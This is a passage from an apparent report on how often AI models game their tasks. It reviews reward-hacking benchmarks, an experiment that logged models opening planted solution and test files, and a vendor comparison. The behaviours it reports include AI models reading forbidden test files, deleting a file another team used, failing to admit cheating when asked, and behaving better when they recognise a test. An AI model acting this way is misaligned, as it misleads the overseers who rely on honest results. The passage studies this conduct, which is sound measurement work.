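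Later measurements vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. It also found much more cheating in R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a V3 base model, so the comparison supports a link between reinforcement learning and cheating, though it covers only one pair of models.

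In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded every time a model opened one of these files, so the measurement did not rely on a judge's opinion. They then varied the instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
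| A shortcut may exist, so avoid it | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The second row is probably closest to real use, where a developer can forbid cheating but doesn't know which shortcuts exist. Models also cheated more on harder tasks. These rates are lower bounds for cheating in general, because the software detected only the planted shortcut. The first row may overstate bad intent, however. A note in the folder described the contents but did not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 read the tests and told the user that it had.

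Four of the models also took two other cheating tests. They cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and on at most 2% in the other. GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate of the four in Roth and colleagues' test but the lowest in the test with the 78% to 100% range. A model's "hacking rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI models cheat, in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did well. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If each model had 125 runs, 0.8% is a single run. The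 test also counted actions that cross a boundary without fooling a checker, such as deleting a large file that another team was using.

These results don't establish a steady decline. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tests more than any earlier model. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate comes from different tasks, so the two findings can't show how much OpenAI's models improved in between. But the large gap between developers at the same date suggests that a developer's choice of training affects the rate.

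Better rewards are one plausible reason for the low rates. Anthropic found that a warning sign it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its production models, and it hypothesizes that updated training environments were responsible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that closing off shortcuts in the test environments cut cheating by 88% without reducing correct work. This shows that models cheat less when they have fewer opportunities, but it doesn't show that they had become less willing to cheat.

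Concealment could also lower some measured rates. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A measurement based on what models report about themselves would therefore miss many cases. Logs of opened files, like those Roth and colleagues used, don't depend on the model's honesty, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would still get a low rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment that later appeared in the cybersecurity incidents.

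The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations. A better experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the faulty rewards repaired for only one, and compare how often each cheats on work that neither could easily recognise as a test.
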